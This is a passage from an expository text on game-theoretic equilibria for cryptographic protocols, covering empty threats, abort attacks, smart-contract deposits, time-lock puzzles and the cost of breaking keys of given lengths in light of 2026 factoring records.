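The most obvious objection is that a player who maximises expected payoff would choose Y over X. With κ = 20, X pays 1 on average. Y has roughly a one in a million chance of paying about 1.1 trillion, so it averages more than a million. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium disregards that prize as κ grows, and an economist might reasonably reply that a player who ignores it is no longer maximising any familiar quantity.

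Psomas and colleagues answer that events of negligible probability should not affect incentives, and they regard pseudo-Nash equilibrium as the natural extension of Nash equilibrium to games that depend on a parameter. They think a player should be indifferent between two payoffs if no polynomial-time observer can tell them apart, even after polynomially many plays. This indifference is more plausible for someone who plays a few times than for someone who can play without limit. A software agent that plays Y ten million times with κ = 20 can expect to win the prize nine or ten times, which is a noticeable difference.

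Pseudo-Nash equilibrium also fails to account for rare, very large losses. Suppose an equilibrium strategy pays 1 but loses 2^(2κ) if a signature is forged, which happens with probability 2^−κ, and a safe alternative always pays 0.9. The risky strategy has the higher average in almost every comparison, so switching to the safe one does not count as an improvement. Yet the risky strategy's expected payoff is roughly −2^κ, and someone liable for the loss, such as an insurer, would want to know about it. The theorem can therefore guarantee an equilibrium that a cautious player has good reason to leave.

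For ordinary bargains, whose payoffs do not grow with the key length, neither objection matters much. A loss of $1 billion with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ has an expected cost of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ dollars. A computational Nash proof covers such losses as well as gains, both measured in expected money.

### Players who reason backwards

A different objection is about what happens when players think ahead to the rare event. Kol and Naor's *Cryptography and Game Theory* raised it against earlier protocols for rational secret sharing, long before Psomas and colleagues' paper.

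In those protocols, a dealer hands out new shares in every iteration. With a small probability β the shares are for the real secret, and otherwise they are for a fake one. Everyone is supposed to broadcast their share, and if anyone doesn't, the others stop. A player who cheats will most likely do so in a fake iteration and lose the chance to learn the real secret, so cheating isn't worthwhile if β is small enough. Instead of relying on the dealer throughout, the players can run a cryptographic protocol to produce the new shares. The messages of that protocol then contain information about the secret, which stays hidden only because the players' computing power is limited.

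Kol and Naor consider a player who follows this protocol but also tests one possible key in each iteration. The others can't punish this, because the player's messages are the same as before. Once the player has tried every key, they are certain to have found the right one and can quit and recover the secret alone. For a 128-bit key, that takes about 3 × 10³⁸ iterations. The protocol will never run that long, but that point is in effect a last round, and backward induction can start from it. Kol and Naor conclude that this extremely rare failure makes the protocol unstable from round 1.

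The same argument applies to the heirs' cut-off, where the last round is explicit. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium does not rule out the cut-off, because it considers only one player's deviation while the others keep to their strategies, and the first step backwards brings no visible gain. Halpern and Teague's test, by contrast, eliminates a strategy if an alternative is never worse and has any chance, however small, of being better. The disagreement is over whether players respond to a difference that they will almost certainly never see.

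The backward argument is hard to believe when the heirs reach the cut-off only 4 times in 10¹⁷ games. According to it, A would withhold her share in the first iteration, even though the others still follow the protocol and withholding cuts her expected payoff by more than half. But if the heirs reach the cut-off once in 125 games, they might well start to worry about the last few iterations, and then about the ones before those.

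Kol and Naor avoid the problem by changing the protocol. They use an encryption scheme with two kinds of public key, which a player with limited computing power cannot tell apart. One kind works normally. The other, which they call meaningless, produces ciphertexts that nobody can decrypt, even with unlimited computing power. In each iteration the players encrypt their shares with a new key, broadcast the results, and only then learn which kind of key it was. All iterations before the last use meaningless keys, so an attacker learns nothing from their messages, however long it spends on them. After any number of iterations, following the protocol is still a best response up to negligible gains.

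The protocol does not need simultaneous broadcasts, but without them it takes longer as the number of possible results grows. Kol and Naor give no general guarantee that it remains secure when run alongside other protocols. Their earlier secret-sharing scheme resists backward induction without relying on limits to computing power. *Games For Exchanging Information* shows that such a scheme must draw its shares from an unbounded range, because protocols with values from a bounded range cannot have some of the most desirable properties.

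Pseudo-Nash equilibrium doesn't distinguish a protocol that survives backward induction from one that merely makes reaching the last iteration unlikely. In the games that Psomas and colleagues define, each player chooses a whole program before play begins, and the definition compares the programs' total payoffs. If A reaches the last iteration, she does better by withholding her share, but the definition doesn't require her choice at that point to be optimal. Like the Nash condition, it also doesn't cover collusion among heirs.

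## Checking negotiations that take several steps

Computational Nash and pseudo-Nash equilibrium both compare whole programs that the players choose before the game begins. But in a bargain with offers, replies and openings, players also make decisions along the way, and a program that seemed sensible at the start may call for a move that its owner no longer wants to make.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

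Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain 10 from a deal. The buyer makes one offer and the seller replies. The game tree looks like this (the buyer's payoff first):

- The buyer offers an even split, and the deal closes: 5, 5
- The buyer offers the seller only 2:
  - The seller accepts: 8, 2
  - The seller walks away: 0, 0

If the seller plans to walk away from the low offer, the buyer does best by offering an even split. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The buyer would get 0 instead of 5 by offering less, and the seller loses nothing by planning to walk away because the buyer never makes the low offer. But a seller who received the low offer would get 2 by accepting it and 0 by walking away. The plan is an *empty threat*, a punishment that sustains the equilibrium but that the player would not carry out.

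Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which also applies at points in the game tree that the players never reach. Under this requirement, the seller accepts the low offer, so the buyer, who can predict this, makes it.

### Why subgame perfection fits cryptography badly

In the envelope game with the cube scheme, player 2 receives a string such as 13 and flips a coin. A program that chooses 1 when given 13 would do better, and it is tiny and very fast because the answer is built in. Every other string has a program like this too, so flipping a coin is not optimal at any point where player 2 moves. The equilibrium therefore fails the test, even though no player could find the right program in time.

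Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) show with an example in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* that one obvious repair is too weak. It requires the prescribed strategy to do as well as any fixed program only after most of the messages that could arrive. In the example, player 1 picks a random string and sends a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, and player 2 tries to guess the original. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The payoffs change if either player sends a string of zeros. If both send it, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2.

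Suppose both players choose at random among the other strings. Player 1 wins almost always and gets nearly 1. She could get 2 by sending the zeros if player 2 also replied with the zeros, and he would want to, since he would otherwise get −2. His plan to answer with a random guess is therefore an empty threat. The weaker condition does not rule out this threat, because it ignores messages that never or almost never arrive, and player 1 never sends the zeros in this equilibrium.

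### Threat-free Nash equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues' solution starts from the observation that a bad move undermines an equilibrium only if it acts as a threat, deterring the other player from doing something that would otherwise benefit them. When player 2 fails to break a commitment, he plays badly in a sense, but player 1 benefits, so she has no reason to change her own behaviour.

They define this by working backwards from the last round. Player i faces an *ε-threat* in a round if she could play that round differently and gain more than ε, provided that nobody makes empty threats afterwards. In symbols, her expected payoffs must satisfy

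u_i(π) > u_i(π′) + ε

for every way π that the game could continue after her new move and every way π′ that it could continue after the prescribed one, counting only continuations without ε-threats in later rounds. An *ε-threat-free Nash equilibrium* is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an ε-threat in any round.

In the bargain above, with ε = 0, the only threat-free continuation after a low offer is for the seller to accept. The buyer could then get 8 instead of 5, so the even split fails the test. It also fails if ε is 0.1, but it passes if ε is 2, because the seller loses only 2 by walking away and the definition allows losses of up to ε.

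The definition looks at whole rounds because a player could face many small threats, one after each possible message, that are each below ε but add up to ε or more. To adapt it to cryptography, Gradwohl and colleagues restrict the game, for each κ and ε, to programs that break the protocol with an advantage of at most ε. Every polynomial-time program must be allowed once κ is large enough. Strategies that are threat-free in each of these restricted games form a *computational threat-free Nash equilibrium*.

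The fair coins in the envelope game pass this test. Gradwohl and colleagues prove it for a version where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0:

1. In the last round, player 1 already opens every winning commitment, and perfect binding prevents her from opening a losing one as something else.
2. In the round before, no admitted program lets player 2 guess her choice with probability above 1/2 + ε.
3. In the first round, player 1 wins half the time against a fair coin however she seals her choice. If a careless way of sealing it gave player 2 something better than a coin, she would win less often.

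The concept of a threat-free equilibrium covers only games in which two players take turns, with a partial extension to games that end in a simultaneous move. Gradwohl and colleagues leave general simultaneous moves, more players and collusion for later work. They do give a shortcut for showing that an equilibrium is threat-free. It is enough that no other equilibrium is better for both players and that neither player can harm the other by deviating alone.

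### Using the information sets of the ideal game

In their envelope-game paper, Halpern and colleagues solve the same problem differently. They start from *sequential equilibrium*, where each player has beliefs about which situation within an information set they are in, and every move must be a best response given those beliefs. In the real game, each string that player 2 might receive is a separate information set, which is why the program that recognises 13 is a problem. Their *computational sequential equilibrium* puts all situations that a polynomial-time player cannot tell apart back into one set. Player 2's strategy then only has to be nearly optimal on average over the strings in the set. A program that recognises 13 wins on one string among an enormous number, so its average gain is negligible.

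The definition also has to cover situations that the players never reach in equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues therefore assume that every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability, and then let these probabilities shrink to zero.

Another transfer theorem covers computational sequential equilibrium. If the real game represents the ideal one, and players in the ideal game never forget what they knew or did, then every sequential equilibrium of the ideal game yields a computational sequential equilibrium of the real one. The theorem applies to any number of players and to games with hidden moves, which makes it much more general than the threat-free concept. An analyst can therefore look for empty threats in the ideal game, using standard methods.

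However, this theorem needs the strict form of representation, in which every real move corresponds to a specific ideal move and both games have the same number of moves. An ordinary simulation-based security proof is enough for computational Nash equilibrium when payoffs are bounded, but it compares the results of complete programs, so it does not show that a player would still want to follow the protocol halfway through.

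### When no protocol can replace the mediator

The card-drawing protocol of Dodis, Halevi and Rabin relies on a threat to hold a cheater to the lowest payoff that the other player can force. In chicken, this threat is credible because a player who dares while the cheater swerves gets 7, the best payoff in the game. In other games, carrying out the threat may also hurt the punisher, in which case it isn't credible.

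Gradwohl and colleagues punish with a Nash equilibrium instead, since neither player wants to leave one. Suppose two carriers have to choose the same port. If both go north, they get 2 and 1. If both go south, they get 1 and 2, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both choose at random, which is worth only 2/3 to each. To share the advantage fairly, they flip a coin together:

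1. Carrier 1 commits to a random bit.
2. Carrier 2 sends a random bit openly.
3. Carrier 1 opens her commitment. If the bits match, both go north, and otherwise both go south.

Each carrier's expected payoff is 1.5. Carrier 1 learns the result first, and if it is south, she might prefer not to open. But if either carrier stops, both switch to choosing at random, so she would get 2/3 instead of 1. This method works for any weighted mixture of Nash equilibria, as long as no other mixture of the same equilibria is better for both players. Halpern and colleagues use a similar protocol for more than two players and don't need that condition.

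A mediator is most valuable, though, when private advice achieves more than any mixture of Nash equilibria, as in chicken. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen) shows that a protocol can replace such a mediator without empty threats if and only if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to the player who receives it as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The advice in chicken meets this condition, because the least valuable instruction, to swerve, is worth 14/3, and a player's worst Nash equilibrium is worth 2.

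The condition can easily fail in other games. For example, a mediator's advice might be worth 17 on average, while the only Nash equilibrium gives 16 and one particular instruction is worth 15. A player who receives this instruction first will stop the protocol to get 16 instead. The other player can threaten something worse than 16, but the threat isn't credible. This problem doesn't arise when a mediator advises both players at once, because neither can stop the other from hearing the advice.

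Sometimes the players can avoid the bad instruction, without lowering their payoffs, by changing the odds with which the cards are drawn. Hubáček and colleagues prove that this is not always possible. For every number of moves per player above three, there is a two-player game with a correlated equilibrium whose payoffs no protocol can achieve without empty threats. Both players do better under that equilibrium than under some that a protocol could achieve. Longer encryption keys do not help, because the problem lies in the players' incentives.

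Hubáček and colleagues also point out that the player who learns her advice last can reveal it to the other player. This deviation is even harder to punish than stopping, because the protocol may be over by then, with no step left in which anyone could react.

They also show that replacing mediators in general requires stronger cryptography than a commitment. Any method that achieves the payoffs of all correlated equilibria that aren't mixtures of Nash equilibria would also provide *oblivious transfer*, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which.

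### Keys that will break eventually

Cooperation can unravel backwards from a known last round. Kol and Naor found that a breakable key creates such a round even in a protocol with no time limit. The round comes when a player who tests one key per round has tried them all.

They call a protocol *immune* if following it is still a computational equilibrium after any number of rounds in which everyone has followed it. In their model, the security parameter grows by one each round, so an attacker who tests one new key per round, against keys of κ + 1, κ + 2, κ + 3 bits and so on, succeeds with a total probability of at most 2^−κ, even if the game never ends.

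Longer keys are not enough if the early messages contain information about a secret that stays valuable, because an attacker can store those messages and keep trying to break the old key. Kol and Naor's meaningless keys, described earlier, prevent this in every round but the last.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, object that immunity covers only situations that arise when everyone follows the protocol. In their own equilibrium for repeated games, the strategies must be nearly optimal after any history, whatever the players have stored in memory. To achieve this, punishments last for a limited time, so that players have reason to carry them out, and the players use each key only briefly. A program with the current key built in always exists, but it gains only until the players replace the key. This works when each round's stake is small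 compared with the total, as in a long series of orders, but not for a single large contract, where the risk can't be spread over many rounds.

Immunity alone also doesn't guarantee stability. Kol and Naor note that the ordinary one-round reconstruction of a shared secret is immune when more players take part than are needed, even though staying silent weakly dominates sending a share.

### The player who sees the result first

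After two players seal their choices, one has to open first. The other then knows the result and can *abort* (stop the protocol early). Binding only stops a player from opening a different choice, so it does not prevent aborting.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips when Half the Processors Are Faulty* (Cleve, 1986) proves that revealing the result gradually, over many messages, cannot completely solve the problem. Suppose two players want to flip a fair coin, and at every stage each has a fallback result to use if the other stops. Their fallbacks start out independent, agreeing half the time, and must always agree after the last message. If the protocol has m messages, at least one message must therefore raise the probability of agreement by 1/(2m) or more, which is one percentage point for 50 messages. Around that message, one player knows more about the result than the other's fallback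 reflects, and can bias the coin by stopping at the right moment. Cleve showed that one of the players can always bias the coin by at least some constant divided by m, in polynomial time.

Such a bias is not negligible for any polynomial number of messages. The theorem also rules out any procedure that always delivers both openings or neither, because the players could use it to get a fair coin by committing to random bits, exchanging the openings and adding the bits. Two firms that exchange signatures on a contract have the same problem at the last message. The firm that already has the other's signature can wait, and complete the contract only if prices move in its favor.

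Checking that each disclosed message is correct doesn't stop a sender from withholding unfavourable ones. Azar, in a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, considers a sender who promises to generate a message by a fixed random rule and then disclose it. A sender who sees the message first can suppress it. To prevent this, the receiver has to obtain the message, with a certificate, before the sender learns what it is. Azar proves that this requires cryptography as powerful as general secure two-party computation.

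Players can still limit how much anyone gains by aborting. Gradwohl and colleagues discuss protocols that release two secrets so slowly that if one player stops, their chance of knowing the result never exceeds the other's by more than ε. If the payoffs are bounded, nobody gains more than a small multiple of ε by stopping, and the protocol is also nearly threat-free. But ε shrinks only polynomially as the number of rounds grows, so the result is weaker than a computational equilibrium. Cleve's bound implies that, for coin flips, halving the permitted advantage eventually requires about twice as many messages. This tradeoff may be acceptable when negotiating a small payment, but less so for a company takeover.

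### Deposits and confirmations

Another remedy is to make misbehaviour expensive. Hubáček and Yeo designed their deposit protocol for a smart contract that cannot observe the game itself, which may take place anywhere. It works as follows:

1. Each player locks a deposit in the contract, and they agree on three times.
2. At the first time, the contract publicly draws a pair of moves from an agreed list, using a public source of random numbers.
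3. At the second, the players make their moves.
4. At the third, each player sends a *confirmation bit*, 1 if the other followed the advice and 0 if not. A player gets the deposit back if the other player's bit is 1. If it is 0, the contract burns the deposit, so that nobody gets it.

The deposit of player i is

d_i = (highest payoff i can get in the game) − (lowest payoff i can get from the list) + 1.

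A player who disobeys and loses the deposit therefore ends up with at least 1 less than the worst advice would have given them. If the list for chicken contains only the outcome where both players swerve, the deposit is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2, and a player who dares ends up with 5 instead of 6. If the list also includes the two outcomes where one player dares, the lowest payoff is 2 and the deposit rises to 6. Hubáček and Yeo's example uses the shorter list with a deposit of 10 coins, more than the 2 their formula requires.

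The burning rule makes the threat of a complaint credible. If a complaint burned both deposits, the victim would lose money by complaining, so the cheater could count on the victim to stay silent. Every outcome on the list must also be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Otherwise, the players could agree to ignore the advice, play something better for both, and each report that the other had obeyed it.

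The exact equilibrium described earlier relies on players confirming truthfully as well as simultaneously. But a player's bit affects only the other player's deposit, never their own payoff. So every combination of bits is a Nash equilibrium in the last step, including false accusations and false confirmations. Hubáček and Yeo select the truthful equilibrium and suggest that players would choose it out of concern for their reputations.

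This indifference makes the protocol vulnerable to bribes. Suppose player 1 dares in chicken and then offers player 2 a payment of 0.5 if he confirms that she swerved. He gains 0.5 by lying, and she finishes with 6.5 instead of 6. The proof that players will not renegotiate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to the moves and bits, not side payments. Player 2 could insist on more than 1, which would remove her profit, and a larger deposit would let him demand more, but the formula alone does not guarantee that he will.

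### Envelopes that open on time

The confirmations have to be simultaneous because a player who has already sent hers can no longer influence the other. Hubáček and Yeo replace simultaneous delivery with a combination of encryption and a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that takes a known number of steps and that extra computers cannot speed up.

Each player encrypts the confirmation with a fresh key and hides the key behind the solution to a puzzle. With small numbers, for example, a player could multiply the secret primes 3 and 11, publish 33, and ask for the result of squaring 2 five times, taking the remainder on division by 33 each time. The successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The player who made the puzzle can use a shortcut because they know the primes. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 2⁵ = 32, and the player can replace 32 by 12, its remainder on division by (3 −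 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Dividing 2¹² = 4,096 by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. To hide a key of 10, the player adds this solution and publishes 10 + 4 = 14.

The shortcut saves little work with five squarings but a lot with billions. Both players send their encrypted confirmations before the deadline, using puzzles that take longer to solve than the time remaining. After the deadline, they can reveal their keys to save work. If one refuses, the contract solves the puzzle and opens the message anyway. This comes close to the earlier example in which "the envelopes open at noon", which an ordinary commitment can't provide. A player can still refuse to send anything before the deadline, so the rules need to penalize players who do this.

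The conditions are stricter than for an ordinary commitment. The encryption must be secure, factoring must be hard, and repeated squaring must have no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the primes. The players also need to know how fast anyone can do the squaring. A player with hardware ten times faster than expected could read the other's message in a tenth of the planned time. Blockchains add blocks at irregular intervals, so the puzzles need a safety margin. Somebody also has to pay for the computation if the keys don't arrive.

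Hubáček and Yeo show that, under these conditions, the equilibrium carries over in its computational form. The game with puzzles differs from the ideal one only if a player breaks the encryption or solves a puzzle much too early. Both events have negligible probability and the payoffs are fixed, so the expected gain from them is negligible.

### Extortion with a second contract

In the last step of the deposit protocol, each player controls the other's deposit. One could demand money for returning it, but this threat is weak because the victim cannot be sure that paying will get the deposit back. The extortioner can remove this doubt by locking a sum larger than the demand in a separate smart contract, which releases the sum only if the extortioner returns the deposit when the victim pays and burns it when the victim refuses. Breaking the promise would then cost the extortioner more than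 it could gain, which makes the threat credible. The seller in the first example could use the same technique to commit credibly to refusing low offers.

What happens to the extortioner's locked money depends on what the victim does next, so the victim can lock money in a third contract and make a counter-demand. Hubáček and Yeo show that if the victim has at least as much money as the extortioner, copying each of the extortioner's steps works, because the extortioner runs out of money first and has to give in. If the extortioner is richer, the victim pays immediately. The demand can reach almost half of the extortioner's funds, or the victim's cost of going to court if that is lower.

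Hubáček and Yeo conclude that the protocol is safe from extortion when every outcome on the list pays both players the same, as when both swerve in chicken, and unsafe otherwise. To keep the analysis tractable, they assume that the players have no money during the game beyond their deposits. That is unlikely to hold for companies or their software agents, and by their own argument, a player with more money in reserve could extort the other even after an equal split. The limit set by legal costs also applies only if the victim can identify the extortioner, because the public contract is good evidence of the threat but a court needs somebody to hold responsible.

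## Putting numbers on stakes, key sizes and computing power

The equilibrium theorems describe what happens as κ grows without limit, but a firm that signs a contract uses a key of fixed length. Whether the other side would gain by attacking that key depends on the money at stake, the chance of success and the price of computing power.

### A test for one key length

Let V be the extra amount that a player would get from a successful attack. Let δ(T) be the chance that an attack of T steps succeeds, and C(T) its cost. The attack is unprofitable if

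V × δ(T) < C(T)

for every T that the player can afford. The cost includes everything the player gives up by deviating. In the auction described earlier, bidder C loses $30 by overbidding before he has computed anything.

*Concrete security* gives the value of δ(T) for a specific key length, with claims such as "no attack of at most 2⁶⁰ steps succeeds with probability above 2⁻²⁰". A scheme has *b bits of security* if an attack of T steps succeeds with probability at most T/2^b, for every T. A scheme with 80 bits of security satisfies the quoted claim, because 2⁶⁰/2⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰.

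The expected gain V × δ looks like this for three stakes and three chances of success:

| Stake | δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ | δ = 2⁻⁸⁰ | δ = 2⁻¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $8 × 10⁻²² | $3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| $1 million | $9 × 10⁻⁷ | $8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | $3 × 10⁻³³ |
| $1 billion | $0.0009 | $8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The largest of these gains is less than a tenth of a cent. All nine are too small to matter if the attacker has only one try, perhaps because the seller's software ends the negotiation after an invalid signature. But a player who holds a ciphertext or a commitment can test keys on their own computers for as long as they like. The analyst then has to compare each entry, which is the gain from a single test, with the price of that test.

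A recent computation gives a rough idea of that price. An RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition found the prime factors of an 862-bit number. The work took as much computing as one graphics processor does in about 13.5 years, worth about $400,000 at market prices. A key of that length has about 74 bits of security, according to *New RSA number factored*. Dividing $400,000 by 2⁷⁴ steps gives roughly $2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per step.

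If testing one key costs about the same, trying all the keys of a 40-bit scheme would cost 0.002 cents. An 80-bit scheme would take 2⁶ = 64 times as much work as Lu's number, or about $26 million, and a 128-bit scheme would cost $7 × 10²¹. The expected gain and the cost of such a search both grow in proportion to T, so the search is profitable whenever V exceeds the cost of trying every key, whatever the attacker's budget. A 40-bit commitment cannot protect even a $1,000 deal, although the expected gain from each test is less than a billionth of a dollar. An 80-bit commitment protects a $1 million deal but not a $1 billion one.

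In factoring, by contrast, an attacker who stops halfway gains almost nothing. The analyst can therefore compare V with the full cost of the attack, and then ask whether the attacker can raise that much.

A security proof for a whole protocol can also guarantee less security than the scheme it relies on. The proof for pseudo-Nash equilibrium, for example, turns a test on many samples into a test on one, which divides the test's advantage by the number of samples. With a million samples, a bound of 2⁻¹²⁸ on the advantage for one sample guarantees a bound of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸ for all of them together.

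### One attack on many negotiations

Suppose two agents play the same game a million times, with a fresh key each time. If the attacker has to start again in every game, repetition multiplies both the expected gain and the cost by a million, so an unprofitable attack stays unprofitable. However, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises to about 61% if each succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰.

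Repetition makes an attack more profitable when part of the work can be reused. Attack software that costs $50,000 to write and earns 10 cents per game would not be worth writing for one game, but over a million games it would make a profit of $50,000.

The stakes rise much faster if a single key signs everything. For example, a million contracts worth $1,000 each might be signed with an 80-bit scheme. If each contract has its own key, an attacker would spend about $26 million to forge a signature worth $1,000. If one key signs them all, the same amount would let the attacker forge contracts worth $1 billion in total.

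Separate keys do not always prevent this. If every encrypted contract opens with the same standard sentence, an attacker can encrypt that sentence under a guessed key and compare the result with all million ciphertexts at once. Each guess then has a million chances to be right, which reduces the scheme's security by about 20 bits. Mixing a different random value into each encryption forces the attacker to test each contract separately.

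### Factoring records

Attacks become easier over time, and factoring records are one way to track this. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* explains that RSA Laboratories published a list of challenge numbers for this purpose and that researchers use the results to choose key lengths. A core-year in the table is one processor core running for a year, so it is not comparable with a GPU-year.

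| Challenge number | Length | Date | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | about 4,000 core-years, including a second problem |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

The first two figures come from *New RSA factoring challenge solved* (2019) and *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The record then stood for more than six years before it was broken twice in 16 days. Gudipati (2026) records the larger of Lu's two primes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, published both of his primes in *RSA-896* (2026) and credits the company's model Claude. Such primes are hard to find but easy to check. For example, Weis's primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and the challenge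 number also ends in 391.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both researchers had AI coding agents adapt existing open-source software to run on GPUs. An early Scientific American article said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's own agent. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days, which implies about 1,100 GPUs working at once. Both runs used idle machines. An attacker who already owns such machines pays mainly for electricity, so the market price can overstate C(T).

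To estimate the work for longer keys, one can use the standard formula for the number field sieve, the fastest known factoring method on ordinary computers. For a number N, the work grows roughly like

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years at a cost of $27 million. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 and would cost $3 × 10¹⁶. These extrapolations are rough because the formula leaves out memory and smaller terms.

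The estimate for 1,024 bits is probably already too high. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure against these attacks. A 1,024-bit key may still protect a single small purchase, but it is a poor choice for a marketplace that signs all its contracts with one key.

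### How long each tool has to last

A sealed bid has to stay hidden until the bidder opens it. If the auction lasts an hour, even an 896-bit key might be long enough, because an attacker would need about 263,000 GPUs to do 30 GPU-years of work in that time. But the attacker can start as soon as the auctioneer publishes the key. If the auctioneer uses the same key for a month, attackers have longer than the ten days Weis needed.

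Losing bidders may never want to open their bids, because the bids could reveal their costs to competitors years later. The reversed commitment scheme from the envelope game is better for them because it hides the bid unconditionally. Nobody gains by breaking its binding property once the auction is over.

A signature has to resist forgery for as long as anyone might dispute the contract. In 2026, Matthew McPherrin factored the RSA keys of a 1990s certificate authority, an organisation that vouched for other people's public keys (TLDR Dev, 2026). A forger with such a key could sign a new document and backdate it. The parties can guard against this by recording a hash of each contract on a trusted ledger when they sign it, since a later forgery would have no entry from that time.

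Confidential terms often have to stay secret for years, and an eavesdropper can store the encrypted messages until breaking them becomes practical. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a December 2026 advisory that adversaries are already doing this (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect the stored copies. If prices stay sensitive for ten years and a firm needs three years to replace its encryption, the old scheme has to resist attack for 13 years.

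### An attack that matters only for enormous keys

The factoring records reduced the work needed to break keys of particular lengths, but did not change how that work grows with key length. In November 2026, Anthropic announced results of the opposite kind for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices are the basis of several *post-quantum* schemes, which should also resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, has standardized two of these schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

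The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about *module lattices*, the structured lattices that both standards use, in *quasi-polynomial* time. To illustrate with made-up formulas, suppose the best earlier attack on a scheme of size n took 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the new attack is useless because it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the old one takes 2²⁵⁶. At n = 16,384, the new attack is faster, taking 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

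CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the real algorithm takes vastly more computation to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA than earlier methods do. It also needs a large quantum computer. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

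The equilibrium theorems could survive such an attack too. Quasi-polynomial time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so a polynomial-time player's chance of success could remain negligible. But that chance would shrink more slowly than cryptographers had believed, which could be enough to break an equilibrium whose payoffs grow like 2^κ.

### Undisclosed weaknesses and the move to new standards

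Cryptographers rate a scheme's security in bits, based on the best attack they know. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

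Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, as advising people to assume that it concerns anything that uses RSA or *elliptic curves*, another common basis for signatures and key exchange. Tsai also quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap.

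If Valsorda is right, many agent transactions are affected, because Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a 256-bit curve for signatures. Cryptographers used to estimate that such curves provided about 128 bits of security. An analyst using that estimate in November would have found an attack on any contract far from profitable. Now nobody outside a small group can work out the attack cost C(T), and it may differ greatly between two parties to a bargain.

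Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer, so the usual hiding and binding assumptions fail if a player might own one. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney that fewer than a million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit number. It lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware. Ordinary secret keys and hashes are less exposed, because a quantum search takes about the square root of the usual number of steps and doubling the key length makes up for that.

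The same site lists NIST's plans to discourage RSA from 2030 and disallow it from 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move sooner, having brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US national security systems also face an earlier deadline, 1 January, under the NSA's list of approved algorithms. CIRG recommends continuing the transition despite the lattice results, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources.

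CIRG also encourages *hybrids*, which combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. A contract might be valid only with both an RSA signature and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both. This is a sensible precaution for a bargain that will matter for years, because either scheme may have a weakness that is not yet publicly known.

### Faulty code

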